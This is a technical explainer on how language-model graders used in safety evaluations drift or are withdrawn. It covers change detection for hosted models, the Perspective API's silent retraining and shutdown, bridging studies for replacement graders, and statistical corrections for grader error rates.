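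These tests can miss a fault that affects only a few requests. If 1% of requests go to a faulty server, ten test requests will all avoid it about 90% of the time. In *You've Changed*, Dima, Foulds and colleagues (2025) used much larger samples. They had five old OpenAI models write thousands of invented reviews, news stories and tweets, then measured features such as length, mood, range of vocabulary and how predictable each text was to GPT-2. With 22,000 texts in each set, the GPT-2 measure detected a rise of four or five percentage points in the share written by a different model, but missed a rise of one point. Generating so much text is too expensive for routine checks. But an evaluator who has already stored thousands of messages from a simulated user could use the same tests to compare two periods at almost no cost, as long as the scenarios and tested models were the same in both.

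The most promising method for text-only services uses the small variations in output that usually make changes harder to detect. In *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026) look for prompts for which the model has two almost equally likely first tokens. At temperature zero, tiny rounding differences then determine which token appears. To find them, the evaluator sends many very short prompts three times each and keeps those that get more than one answer. The evaluator then sends each chosen prompt 50 times and saves the results for comparison.

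Suppose a model answers a prompt with "The" 25 times and "A" 25 times. Even a slight change to the model will probably break the tie, so that it answers "The" every time. Three repeats of one prompt aren't enough to detect the change, because an unchanged model would give the same token all three times in a quarter of cases. With five such prompts, the chance that an unchanged model would give three identical answers to each prompt is (1/4)⁵, or about 1 in 1,000.

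The method reached an AUC of 0.9 with hourly checks costing $2.20 a year. At that cost, the best text-only rival reached 0.61. The researchers found at least one suitable prompt on about three quarters of 131 commercial endpoints. The method fails if the provider hides the model's reasoning, because the first token is then invisible, and it works less well on models that don't accept a temperature of zero.

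Over 23 days, Chauvin and colleagues used it to watch 53 endpoints, mostly cheap ones, and found lasting changes on eight. Together AI's public changelog confirms one of these changes. On 29 January 2026, the company began sending requests for a Mistral model with 7 billion parameters to a different one with 14 billion. An evaluator who used that model as a grader could have learned of the replacement from the changelog, but a changelog would not have helped with most of the other seven.

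| Method | What the evaluator needs | Best use |
|---|---|---|
| Log probability tracking | A service that returns log probabilities | Frequent checks of a grader, attacker or simulated user |
| Nearly tied prompts | Text, and a temperature at or near zero | Frequent checks when log probabilities are unavailable |
| Model Equality Testing | Text from both periods, with some randomness | Occasional checks for a large change, such as a different model |
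| Ranking against a trusted copy | The weights and hardware to run them | Checking a company that hosts an open-weight model |
| Features of stored text | Thousands of texts from each period | Looking back at saved conversations |

All but one of these methods require data saved from the earlier period, which can't be collected later. The exception is ranking against a trusted copy, because the copy's weights serve as the record. An evaluator who starts using a grader today should therefore save a few dozen replies to "x", with log probabilities if possible, even if the next evaluation is a year away. It also makes sense to repeat the check after each run, in case the model changed during the run.

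### Whether the change affects the grades

A model can change without grading any differently. For example, a provider might install new chips that shift every probability slightly but leave all 200 fraud labels the same. Gao and colleagues found that the size of the change in a model's text explained only about 39% of the variation in how much its accuracy on programming problems changed.

To find out whether a change matters, the evaluator can regrade some old answers, ideally the 150 human-labelled ones used to choose the grader. This costs about 42 cents at GPT-4.1's prices. Suppose the grader labelled 110 of them "refused" in January but only 98 in July, with no changes in the other direction. If each change were equally likely to go either way, the chance of all 12 going the same way would be about 1 in 2,000. The grader has therefore almost certainly become stricter about what counts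 as a refusal, and the evaluator can compare its labels with the human ones to see whether it has also become less accurate.

This check also shows whether a fall in an assistant's refusal rate, say from 75% in January to 69% in July, comes from the assistant or the grader. A change in the assistant can't affect the grades of stored answers, so if those grades have changed, the grader has changed.

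*Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) builds this into continuous monitoring. While the grader scores new answers, it also regularly rescores old ones that have human labels. It is hard to decide when a difference is large enough to act on. A common approach is to run a standard z-test, with a threshold of 0.05, after every new score. Li found that this raised a false alarm on 75% of simulated streams in which nothing had changed, and on 67% in a second dataset. Each test has a small chance of a false alarm, and these chances add up over hundreds of tests.

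In Li's alternative, the evaluator starts with an imaginary dollar and, before rescoring each old answer, bets part of it that the grader has become stricter. If the grader hasn't changed, the bets are fair, and the chance that the dollar ever grows to $20 is at most 1 in 20, however often the evaluator checks. The evaluator uses a second dollar to bet that the grader has become more lenient. If either dollar grows to $20, the evaluator concludes that the grader has changed. The chance of a false alarm over the whole period is at most 10%.

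To test the method, Li replaced one Gemini grader with another partway through each stream. Using 200 labelled answers and rescoring one for every five new items, the method attributed the change to the grader in all 60 runs on the first dataset and in 50 of 60 on the second, where it raised no alarm in the other 10. With 50 labelled answers, rescored a quarter as often, it caught the change in only 4 of 60 runs on each dataset. A small labelled set is therefore enough to reveal a large change in a grader but probably not a subtle one.

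The 60 out of 60 result is weaker evidence of correct attribution than it seems. The new grader was more lenient, and the monitor for the tested system looked only for falling scores, so it was unlikely to attribute the change to the system. Li also tried a stricter grading prompt, which lowered scores. The method then correctly attributed the drop to the grader in 110 of 120 runs on the first dataset and in every run on the second. All of these runs used simulated streams of quality scores for ordinary answers and summaries, so the exact rates may not carry over to safety labels.

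If the grader and the assistant both change, Li's method reports only the change in the grader. The evaluator then has to fix or replace the grader and rescore the assistant's January and July answers before concluding anything about the assistant. Rescoring labelled examples requires neither log probabilities nor text output, so it also works for services that return only a number, such as the Perspective API, whose toxicity scores changed over the years.

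## The Perspective API: a shared grader that changed and then closed

Evaluators could never pin a version of the Perspective API. Jigsaw, a Google subsidiary, launched the service in 2017 to help websites moderate comments, and researchers later adopted it to grade language models. Jigsaw retrained the underlying model without always telling users, and will close the service on 31 December 2026.

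### How a comment filter came to grade language models

A program sends Perspective a short text and gets back scores between 0 and 1. The main score is for toxicity, which Jigsaw's *Using Machine Learning to Reduce Toxicity Online* defines as rude, disrespectful or unreasonable language that is likely to make someone leave a discussion. Other scores cover insults, threats and profanity. In the example in Google's *Get started with Perspective API*, a comment gets 0.9 for toxicity. The service measures only one narrow kind of safety, so a polite letter that tricks pensioners into paying a fake tax bill would probably score close to zero.

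In *RealToxicityPrompts*, Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues (2020) used Perspective because they had at least 80 gigabytes of text, far too much for people to score. They took 100,000 sentences from web pages, 25,000 from each quarter of the toxicity scale, and cut each sentence in half. The tested model writes 25 continuations of each first half, and Perspective scores each continuation. Anything above 0.5 counts as toxic.

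The test produces two main figures. Toxicity probability is the share of prompts that lead to at least one toxic continuation. Expected maximum toxicity (EMT) is the average of the worst scores:

EMT = (1/N) × Σ max(sᵢ₁, …, sᵢ₂₅)

where N is the number of prompts and sᵢ₁ to sᵢ₂₅ are the scores of the 25 continuations of prompt i.

As with Best-of-N attacks, false alarms add up over many attempts. If Perspective wrongly flagged 1% of harmless continuations, a model that never wrote anything toxic would still have a toxicity probability of about 22%. An update that halved the false-alarm rate would lower that probability to about 12%, with no change in the model being tested.

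Perspective was less accurate on text written by a language model than on text from the web. Gehman and colleagues compared its labels with their own and found 88% agreement on 100 web texts, but only 80% on 100 texts written by GPT-2. Researchers used Perspective to grade model-written text for the next six years.

Researchers also disagree about what a score means. According to *aiXamine* (2025), a set of safety tests that uses Perspective as a grader, 0.7 means that seven out of ten human moderators would call the text toxic. Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API*, object that Jigsaw adjusted the scores on a dataset that was half toxic, unlike any real collection of text. If only 5% of an assistant's answers are toxic, and nothing else differs from that dataset, an answer that scores 0.7 has about an 11% chance of being toxic.

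The benchmark HELM, introduced in *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (2022), spread the method further. It included RealToxicityPrompts and also used Perspective to score the text that models wrote in its other main tests. The paper chose Perspective over newer and possibly better classifiers because researchers had studied its faults thoroughly. That was sensible, but those studies described whichever version was running at the time. In Tech Brew's *How Google's forum moderation tool makes AI chatbots nicer* (2023), an engineering manager at Jigsaw said that Google, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic had all used Perspective to help evaluate their models' output.

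### Scoring the same texts again

In *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research*, Pozzobon, Ermiş and colleagues (2023) tested whether Perspective still gave the scores published in earlier papers. They resubmitted the same texts, so any difference had to come from the grader.

"On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research" rescored RealToxicityPrompts, which Gehman and colleagues had scored by September 2020. In the February 2023 scores, the number of toxic prompts had fallen from 21,744 to 11,676, a drop of 46%, although the paper puts it at 49%. About 10,000 prompts had changed from toxic to non-toxic, and 232 had changed the other way. Of the 25,000 full sentences that had been in the top quarter of the scale, about 5,200 remained there.

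Many of the new scores were clearly better. "Semen Padang Football Club is an Indonesian professional football club" scored 0.87 in 2020 and now scored 0.01. The score for the beginning of a sentence about arthropods fell from 0.84 to 0.11. Scores rose for several texts with swearwords buried inside longer words. *A New Generation of Perspective API*, a Google paper, describes a new model for the service that reads text character by character, which might explain some of these changes. But correcting a grader's mistakes breaks comparisons with old results, just as adding new mistakes would.

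HELM's ranking showed how this could mislead readers. HELM gave each model 1,000 of the prompts, collected five continuations of each and published the scores. When it later added models, it kept the old models' scores. In April 2023, Pozzobon and colleagues downloaded the stored continuations of all 37 models and scored them again. HELM's main measure, the share of continuations rated toxic, changed for 13 models. This produced 24 changes in rank, because a model can move when other models' scores change. The table shows four of the models, and rank 1 is the least toxic.

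| Model | Toxic share, published | Toxic share, re-scored | Rank, published | Rank, re-scored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's text-curie-001 | 10.7% | 9.0% | 35 | 23 |
| OpenAI's text-babbage-001 | 10.4% | 9.5% | 32 | 27 |
| OpenAI's text-davinci-002 | 10.1% | 10.1% | 31 | 34 |
| Anthropic's stanford-online-all-v4-s3 | 9.3% | 9.5% | 26 | 31 |

HELM had been running for less than six months when a fall of less than two percentage points moved text-curie-001 up 12 places. The models in the middle of the ranking had therefore never been far apart. The least toxic models hardly moved. Most of them came from Cohere, where Pozzobon and colleagues worked, but anyone can check the result because the outputs and code are public.

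The researchers also re-scored six methods for making GPT-2 less toxic. For one of them, UDDIA, expected maximum toxicity fell from 33.2% to 23.6%, although the text being scored was the same. The UDDIA paper had come out only months earlier, and Pozzobon and colleagues found no announcement from Jigsaw that explained the difference. The other methods' scores also fell, but not all by the same amount. Relative to the other methods, UDDIA now looked worse than it had in its own paper, while DAPT, which trains a model further on non-toxic text, looked better.

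### Why old prompt scores and new output scores don't mix

Papers that use RealToxicityPrompts usually report results separately for toxic and non-toxic prompts. The dataset includes the prompts' 2020 scores, so many researchers, including the HELM team, reused those and scored only their models' new continuations. Their results therefore relied on different versions of Perspective to classify the prompts and the continuations as toxic.

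Suppose 100 prompts were toxic by the 2020 scores, and the current version still scores 54 of them as toxic. The other 46, like the sentence about the football club, no longer count as toxic. A model writes something toxic after 80% of the 54 and 20% of the 46. Its rate of toxic output on toxic prompts is about 52% with the 2020 prompt scores and 80% with the current ones. The old scores make the model look much safer because they include prompts that are less likely to lead to toxic output.

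Updating the prompt scores can also raise the result for non-toxic prompts. If the model had written something toxic after 10% of those prompts, adding 46 prompts with a rate of 20% to the group raises the average. Pozzobon and colleagues found that, for the five models from the original study, re-scoring only the continuations lowered the toxicity figures, while re-scoring the prompts as well raised them again, especially for toxic prompts.

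Even using one version of Perspective throughout does not make HELM's figures comparable with those from other papers, because the evaluation code also differs. Perspective can return one score for a whole text and others for parts of it. Most papers used the whole-text score, while HELM used the score of the first part. HELM also counted identical toxic continuations once but still divided by five, so a model that wrote the same toxic sentence five times would get 20% instead of 100%.

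### What the stored outputs made possible

Nobody outside Jigsaw could run the 2020 version in 2023. Pozzobon and colleagues could detect the change only because earlier researchers had kept both the texts and their scores. HELM had released the outputs of all the models it tested, partly so that others could test whether its conclusions depended on the grader. UDDIA's developers supplied their outputs directly. The study left out methods whose outputs were unavailable, so it can't show how many published comparisons were wrong.

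The paper recommends publishing outputs, scores and the date of scoring. It also suggests re-scoring a fixed set of texts whenever a new model is added to a ranking. If those scores have changed, the benchmark's maintainers should re-score every older model, or mark or remove the results they can't update. With this check, HELM's maintainers would probably have noticed the problem themselves.

Some researchers stopped using the service. *Whispering Experts* (2024) kept the RealToxicityPrompts method but used its own classifier, because Perspective's model could change without notice. But the documentation for garak, a tool that tests language models for weaknesses, still lists graders that call Perspective.

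### The closure

Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* says that the service will remain active until 31 December 2026 and that Jigsaw will not directly help users move to another tool. It attributes the closure to advances in AI and falling demand for a separate toxicity tool. Jigsaw accepted requests for access or higher usage limits only until February 2026. From then on, ten months before the shutdown, a reviewer without an account could no longer get access to check an old result.

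Even people with access may not have time to finish a large scoring job. The sample commands in the code that Pozzobon and colleagues published set a rate limit of 1, presumably one request per second. At that rate, scoring 25 continuations for every prompt in RealToxicityPrompts would take about 29 days, which is longer than the time remaining on 5 December before the service closes. Scoring the 185,000 stored continuations from HELM's 37 models would take a little over two days.

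Hartmann and colleagues found 241 papers that used or studied Perspective. Researchers used it to evaluate language models in 61 of them, tested it as a classifier in 83, used it to study online discussion in 50, used it to filter training data in 29 and criticised it in 18. These counts are probably low, since Hartmann's team couldn't obtain 57 of the papers they looked for.

Using one tool to both filter training data and grade a model's answers can hide the tool's mistakes. One study that Hartmann and colleagues cite found that Perspective scored an abusive Hindi word 0.10 and the same insult in English 0.97. A developer who filtered with Perspective would keep the Hindi insult in the training data. If the model then repeated it, Perspective would rate the answer harmless.

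### What archived scores can replace

Between May and August 2026, Hartmann and colleagues collected Perspective's scores for 5.9 million texts from 77 datasets and published them. Each score has a date, since the service gives no version number. The archive leaves out the texts, so users have to download the original datasets and match the texts to their scores by record number. Some social media posts may no longer be available.

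Someone who builds a new toxicity classifier can run it on the same texts and measure how often it agrees with Perspective. The archive also includes 2026 scores for the prompts in RealToxicityPrompts, which researchers can compare with the scores from 2020. They can't use it to find out how Perspective would have scored a text outside the 77 datasets, such as an answer from an assistant released next year. For the versions that ran between 2020 and 2026, they have only the scores that researchers saved at the time.

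HELM's stored outputs are not among the 77 datasets. Anyone who still has access to Perspective could score them before the end of the year. Researchers could then compare a replacement grader with Perspective on text that language models wrote.

### Ten requirements for a grader

Hartmann and colleagues argue that researchers should build and govern their own measuring tools, and list ten requirements. They consider seven relevant to any measuring tool, two (uncertainty and legitimacy) relevant when people disagree about what the tool should measure, and one (context) specific to abusive language. All ten seem relevant to safety grading, because people disagree about what counts as partial help with fraud, and a grader may need the whole conversation to recognise it. The last column gives an assessment of a general language model hosted by an outside company.

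| Requirement | What it asks for | Can a hosted general model meet it? |
|---|---|---|
| Reproducibility | A recorded, fixed version | Partly, until the snapshot shuts down |
| Validity | A statement of what the tool measures and where it stops working | Yes, if the evaluator tests it |
| Languages | Separate results for each language | Yes, with human labels in each |
| Independence | Open-source software that no company controls, separate from what it grades | No, though the evaluator can avoid grading a company's models with its own |
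| Transparency | Open weights, training data and labelling instructions | Usually not |
| Accountability | Regular outside audits, with published corrections | Partly; outsiders can test it but can't make the provider fix it |
| Sustainability | Funding that survives the loss of one funder | No |
| Uncertainty | Scores that reflect how much people disagree | Only if the evaluator collects several human labels per answer |
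| Legitimacy | A definition agreed in the open with the people affected | Partly, through the grading instructions |
| Context | Information about the speaker, the target and earlier messages | Yes, in the prompt |

Hartmann and colleagues judge that no available toxicity classifier meets the first two requirements together. OpenAI's moderation service is free, as Perspective was, and offers only an alias, so the model behind it may change. They also fault open-weight safety models such as Llama Guard, because users supply the definition of harm in a prompt and rarely keep track of the prompt's versions. This criticism seems too harsh, since an evaluator can save the prompt along with the weights. For new evaluations, Hartmann and colleagues recommend human labels where possible, or open-weight classifiers checked against such labels.

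### How far the case applies to other graders

Perspective had no snapshots and Jigsaw intended to keep improving it, so it resembles a language model called through an alias more closely than a pinned one. It is a poor guide to how often pinned models change, since Chauvin and colleagues saw no large changes in OpenAI's models.

A general language model also gives the evaluator more control over what to measure. The evaluator can instruct it to count partial help with fraud as compliance, and it can read a long answer in full. Perspective takes no instructions, and Hartmann and colleagues report that it scored only the first 501 characters of a text. That limit is enough for the short continuations in RealToxicityPrompts, but Perspective would miss an insult at the end of a long reply.

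The difference matters most when the grader closes. An evaluator who loses access to GPT-4.1 still has the grading instructions and can give them to another model, though it may interpret them differently. Perspective learned what to count as toxic in training, and Jigsaw has not released the model. The 0.5 threshold is of little use without the model, because another classifier may give a score of 0.5 to much milder or harsher language.

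## Replacing a grader that is being withdrawn

On 5 December 2026, an evaluator who grades with GPT-4.1 has 40 days left to compare it with a replacement. The best way is a bridging study, in which both graders score the same stored answers while both are available. Because the answers are the same, any difference in scores beyond random noise comes from the graders. Without such a study, the evaluator can't tell whether a change in the refusal rate from one assistant to the next comes from the assistants or the graders.

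### Setting up the study

1. Start on the day the provider announces the shutdown, because people need part of the notice period to label answers.
2. Choose stored answers from several groups, such as plain refusals, partial help and full instructions, and add a random sample of ordinary answers. Include every assistant whose results will be compared. Then freeze the set, so that nobody can drop awkward answers later.
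3. Have people label each answer without seeing either grader's label.
4. Score the whole set with both graders, using the same instructions and the same code to read the replies.
5. Score it at least twice more with the old grader, to find out how often that grader contradicts itself.
6. Compare the results and decide, using limits written down before the new grader's scores came in.

The evaluator needs both a random sample and a set of hand-picked cases to compare the old and new graders. Harmful answers are often rare. If 5% of answers are harmful, a random sample of 100 will contain about five, too few to measure how many the new grader misses. Hand-picked cases can include more harmful answers, but they are probably harder than normal use and would make both graders look worse than they are.

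An evaluator who changes the grader's model and instructions at the same time can't tell how much each change affected the results. *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?* (2026) gave one safety grader several sets of instructions with the same meaning. The grader consistently judged more responses harmful when the instructions called it a "seasoned content safety specialist" than when they called it an evaluator or an expert. A new grader may work better with new instructions, but the evaluator should run it with the old ones first.

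The repeat runs show how much disagreement to expect from chance. If the old grader changes 1% of its labels when it scores the same answers again, a new grader that disagrees with it on 4% probably grades differently. The same disagreement could be noise if the old grader changes 4% of its own labels.

The smaller the change that matters, the more answers are needed to detect it. *LLM Judges as Raters* compared five pairs of older and newer hosted graders on 977 Brazilian essays, marked out of 1,000. All five replacements changed the average score, by between 19 and 133 points. Scoring 20 essays with both versions detected four of the five changes at least 86% of the time, but the 19-point change needed about 100 essays.

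The same study tried to remove the shifts using human scores. Moving from Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 made the essays look 133 points worse. Adjusting each version to match human scores on 100 essays reduced the difference to almost zero on average, and to within about 13 points in 95% of trials. Individual marks improved less. With one of the cheaper graders, the adjustment still left 26% of the essays on the wrong side of a pass mark of 600.

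Human labelling is the main expense in replacing a grader. Labelling 1,000 answers at a minute each takes about 17 hours, while scoring them three times costs about $8 with GPT-4.1 and $24 with GPT-5.5 at the prices used earlier. The evaluator can reuse the labels later to monitor the new grader.

### What three updates did to the scores

In *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, Zhang and Yang (2026) tested the common assumption that newer graders are stricter, using three pairs of open-weight models with each version fixed to an exact file. The graders scored machine-learning research proposals based on real conference submissions, whose soundness human reviewers had already rated. A labelled set of 48 contained 12 sound, 12 flawed and 24 ordinary proposals. Zhang and Yang then checked the results on a wider pool of 220 proposals, or 300 for Mistral.

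The table gives the change in the average score, measured in standard deviations. A shift of 0.3 would move a proposal from the middle of the old ranking to about the 62nd percentile. The last column shows how much of the top 30% changed, which matters to anyone who uses the scores to pick the best or worst items.

| Update | Shift on the labelled set | Shift on the wider pool | Change in the top 30% |
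|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 to 3.6 | 0.31 more lenient | 0.33 more lenient | 37% |
| Gemma 3 to 4 | 0.30 stricter | 0.11 stricter | 39% |
| Mistral Small 3.1 to 3.2 | 0.65 more lenient | 0.45 more lenient | 59% |

Qwen's shift was clear in both sets. Gemma's shift was unclear in both, because the margin of error included zero on the wider pool, and the result on the labelled set was not statistically significant after correcting for the number of tests in the study. Mistral's average is misleading because the new version gave 93% of the proposals in the pool the same score.

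Some of the change in the top 30% is noise. When the two Qwen versions scored the pool a second time, 24% and 29% of their selections changed, and Zhang and Yang attribute only about 12 percentage points of Qwen's change to the update. The paper's totals for Gemma and Mistral are inconsistent, so the update's effect is harder to estimate for those models. In all three pairs, though, the old and new versions' rankings of the proposals differed more from each other than either version's rankings differed between runs.

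The new Mistral grader failed only in its final scores, which had stopped varying. It still wrote specific reasons for each score, so an evaluator who read a few of them would probably have approved it. When Zhang and Yang asked it only to list defects, it found slightly more in the flawed proposals than in the sound ones. Rewording the instructions brought back some of the variation in scores.

### Origin, order and resolution

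Zhang and Yang divide the failures into three kinds, using a simple model of a grader:

score = g(w·z + b)

Here z is a list of an item's qualities, such as soundness and novelty, w lists the weight given to each, b is a constant, and g turns the total into a score. Suppose a grader scores answers about fraud from 1 (harmless) to 10 (very harmful), and the evaluator counts any score of 6 or more as harmful.

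A change in b shifts every score by the same amount and keeps the answers in the same order. If the new grader scores every answer one point higher, the evaluator can calibrate it by subtracting a point or by counting only scores of 7 or more as harmful. Qwen's change was mostly of this kind.

A change in w alters how answers rank. The old grader might have given a fake tax letter 8 and a list of convincing phrases 4, while the new one gives them 5 and 7. Two answers with the same old score can get different new ones, so no conversion table can correct for the change, and the evaluator has to rescore the old answers. Gemma's update had this problem. The average shift was small, but the new version was stricter by 0.80 standard deviations on the weakest third of the proposals and more lenient by 0.43 on the strongest third.

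If g is almost flat, the grader gives nearly everything the same score, as Mistral did. Calibration can't fix this, because the scores no longer reflect the differences that the evaluator wants to measure.

Zhang and Yang propose checking for these problems in the following order, which takes about 200 requests to the graders.

| Failure | Threshold | Action |
|---|---|---|
| Resolution | One score covers more than half of the items, or the averages for sound and flawed items are less than 0.30 standard deviations apart | Do not use the new grader |
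| Order | The two versions agree less about the order than either does with itself | Rescore the old items or keep the old grader |
| Origin | The versions disagree on more than 10% of pass-or-fail decisions | Calibrate on the labelled set |

If a replacement grader ranks the evaluated models in a different order, an evaluator whose hosted grader is about to shut down can't keep the old one and can only rescore earlier outputs with the replacement or choose a different replacement.

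Zhang and Yang also tested the approach on a move from GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5. The newer version was stricter by 0.45 standard deviations on the labelled set. It still separated sound proposals from flawed ones, and the versions disagreed on 12.5% of pass-or-fail decisions, so the thresholds indicated calibration. On the wider pool, the shift was 0.73 standard deviations and the disagreement was 33%. Calibrating on the 48 labelled proposals reduced the disagreement to 19%.

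The labelled set therefore understated GPT's shift, though it had overstated Gemma's. About 24 well-chosen items were usually enough to diagnose a working grader, but an evaluator who needs the size of a shift should also score a larger random sample.

The GPT test used only the limits on separation and pass-or-fail disagreement. Under the order rule, the evaluator would have had to rescore everything. On a scale where 1 means identical order, agreement between the two GPT versions was 0.85, lower than each version's agreement with itself (0.89 and 0.92). Qwen's update also fails the order rule. Most replacements will probably fail it, because it leaves no margin for small differences.

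The thresholds also work poorly for rare harms. If 95% of an assistant's answers are harmless, even a perfect grader will give 95% of them the same label and fail the resolution test. For rare harms, it makes more sense to measure how many harmful answers the grader catches and how many harmless ones it flags.

Moving to another company's grader is likely to be more disruptive than an update. Zhang and Yang compared 12 pairs of graders from different families and found that 40% to 77% of the top 30% changed. In the worst pair, the graders disagreed on 59% of pass-or-fail decisions.

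### Whether a newer grader is more accurate

*When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026) compared four sizes of Qwen3 and four successive MiniMax releases as graders, using four datasets of answers that people had already judged. In three of the datasets, the grader had to choose the better of two answers. Moving from the smallest Qwen3 model to the next size reliably improved accuracy on two of these three, in one case from 46% to 62%. No other increase in size brought a reliable gain on them. No MiniMax update changed accuracy on the three datasets by more than 2.2 percentage points, and none of the differences was distinguishable from chance.

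Two graders can each be right 85% of the time but make different mistakes, so an evaluator needs to compare their labels answer by answer even when their accuracy is similar.

Yang and colleagues also had graders judge each item several times and took the majority verdict. With the smallest Qwen3 model, five votes raised accuracy only from 46.3% to 48.2%, because the model tended to repeat its mistakes. On that dataset, the correlation between a grader's errors across repeated judgments ranged from 0.66 to 0.97, where 0 means independent errors and 1 means identical ones. A bridging study therefore needs human labels to measure the old grader's accuracy, since rerunning the grader measures only its consistency.

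Zhang and Yang used research proposals, and Yang and colleagues used mostly general preference data. None of these items were safety transcripts, so the shifts could be quite different for answers about fraud. When Zhang and Yang repeated their test on 48 pieces of code, Qwen showed no detectable shift and Mistral's scores did not collapse.

Zhou, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Component Translation and Judge-Labelled Refusal*, had Claude Haiku 5.5 and Qwen3.8 Flash label the same 2,376 answers from a Gemini model. Claude labelled 6.4% of them unsafe and Qwen 17.4%. Five answers were labelled unsafe only by Claude, and 266 only by Qwen. The two graders disagreed on just 49 refusal labels, 25 in one direction and 24 in the other, so their refusal rates were almost the same. An evaluator should check each kind of label separately when replacing a grader, because the new one could leave the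 refusal rate unchanged and nearly triple the unsafe rate.

Nobody labelled those answers by hand, so it isn't clear which grader was more accurate. In a later sample of 185 answers, human labels for unsafe content matched Claude's in 178 cases and Qwen's in 177.

Replacing a grader may change the measured rates more than it changes comparisons between results from the same grader. *0%, 45%, or 99%* (2026), a study of a safety guardrail, regraded all its stored answers with GPT-5 mini in place of GPT-5 nano, and none of its conclusions changed. In a further test, attack success rates varied between graders, partly because some counted an attack outline without the harmful details as a success and others did not.

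### The same answers can pass and fail

In this invented example, a company releases an assistant only if the grader flags no more than 6% of its answers as harmful. People have labelled all 1,000 of the company's stored answers and found 50 harmful ones. The table shows how many answers each grader flags, with the number of flagged answers that are truly harmful in brackets.

| | New grader flags | New grader does not flag | Total |
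|---|---|---|---|
| Old grader flags | 45 (39) | 5 (1) | 50 (40) |
| Old grader does not flag | 35 (8) | 915 (2) | 950 (10) |
| Total | 80 (47) | 920 (3) | 1,000 (50) |

The old grader flags 5% of the answers, so the assistant passes. The new grader flags 8% of the same answers, so it fails.

McNemar's test shows whether such a difference could be chance. It uses only the 40 answers on which the graders disagree. If both graders were equally likely to flag an answer, each disagreement would be like a coin toss, and about 20 would go each way. The test statistic is

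χ² = (35 − 5)² / (35 + 5) = 22.5

A value above 3.84 is significant at the 0.05 level. If the two graders flagged answers at the same rate, the exact chance of a split at least as uneven as 35 to 5 would be about 1 in 720,000, so the new grader almost certainly flags more answers than the old one.

The replacement grader catches seven more harmful answers than the old one but also raises 23 more false alarms. The two graders disagree on 4% of the answers, which is below Zhang and Yang's 10% limit, but their disagreements still reverse the release decision.

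### Correcting both rates

If the company knows how often each grader is wrong, it can estimate the true rate of harmful answers:

corrected rate = (flag rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Sensitivity is the share of harmful answers that the grader flags, and specificity is the share of harmless answers that it leaves unflagged. The formula dates from a 1978 paper by Rogan and Gladen on screening tests. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives it from the fact that some flags are correct and others are false alarms. If θ is the true rate, then

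flag rate = sensitivity × θ + (1 − specificity) × (1 − θ)

and solving for θ gives the correction.

| | Old grader | New grader |
|---|---|---|
| Flag rate | 0.050 | 0.080 |
| Sensitivity | 40/50 = 0.800 | 47/50 = 0.940 |
| Specificity | 940/950 = 0.9895 | 917/950 = 0.9653 |
| Corrected rate | 0.0395/0.7895 = 5.0% | 0.0453/0.9053 = 5.0% |

The corrected rates had to match here because people had labelled every answer. The formula is useful when the company applies the error rates to answers that nobody has labelled.

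The company can also convert the release limit for the new grader. The old limit, 6% of answers flagged by the old grader, corresponds to a true rate of about 6.3%. At that rate, the new grader would flag about 9.1% of answers, so 9.1% is the equivalent limit. The company should set the new limit before grading the next assistant, or it will look as if it moved the limit to get a pass.

Suppose the next assistant also gives 1,000 answers and the new grader flags 90 of them. At 9.0%, the assistant just passes, and the corrected rate is 6.1%. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, show how to include the uncertainty in the grader's error rates when calculating the margin of error. Before a small-sample adjustment, the standard error is

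√[p(1 − p)/n + (1 − θ)² × s₀(1 − s₀)/m₀ + θ² × s₁(1 − s₁)/m₁] / (s₁ + s₀ − 1)

where p is the flag rate, n is the number of new answers, θ is the corrected rate, s₁ and s₀ are the sensitivity and specificity, and m₁ and m₀ are the numbers of harmful and harmless answers that people labelled. This comes to about 1.2 percentage points. With the adjustment, the 95% interval runs from 3.9% to 8.8%, so a narrow pass is weak evidence that the assistant meets the limit.

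When harm is rare, specificity matters most, because almost every answer is harmless and could be wrongly flagged. For the next assistant, the formula gives the smallest standard error when people label about 12 harmless answers for each harmful one.

### Labels beyond the disagreements

Labelling only the 40 disagreements would take 40 minutes instead of 17 hours. It would reveal the seven extra catches and the 23 extra false alarms, but not the two harmful answers that both graders missed or the six harmless ones that both flagged. If the company assumed that the graders were right whenever they agreed, it would count 54 harmful answers instead of 50 and estimate the old grader's sensitivity at 85% instead of 80%.

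Medical researchers call a similar practice discrepant resolution. An appendix to the US FDA's 2007 *Statistical Guidance on Reporting Results from Studies Evaluating Diagnostic Tests* works through an example of the problems this causes. The review *Diagnostic test evaluation methodology* reports that researchers usually advise against the practice because it produces biased estimates.

Checking mainly the disagreements can work if the evaluator has other information. In *Discordant pair analysis for sample efficient model evaluation*, experts reviewed only 307 of 4,302 medical cases. Combining their reviews with other inputs gave an estimated specificity of 87.5%, close to the 88.9% from a separate validation.

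The company in the example could label all 85 answers that at least one grader flagged, plus a random 200 of the 915 that neither flagged. Each of the 200 then counts as about 4.6 answers. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) recommends this kind of weighting when estimating a grader's error rates. If the 200 contain no harmful answers, which is the most likely result, both graders' corrected rates are 4.8%. Without the weights, the old grader's corrected rate would be 1% and the new grader's would be −7%, which is impossible.

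Even with the right weights, the old grader's sensitivity would remain uncertain. Finding no harmful answers among the 200 is compatible with as many as 12 among the 915, so the sensitivity could be anywhere from 67% to 83%.

### When the correction fails

The correction assumes that the grader makes errors at the same rate on every assistant's answers. If the next assistant phrases its refusals differently, the new grader might flag 6% of its harmless answers instead of 3.5%. If 5% of its answers are truly harmful, the grader will then flag 10.4% of all its answers. Correcting that figure with the grader's error rates on the old assistant would give 7.7%, and an assistant that is safe enough would fail. Fine-tuned graders can cause the same problem as they age.

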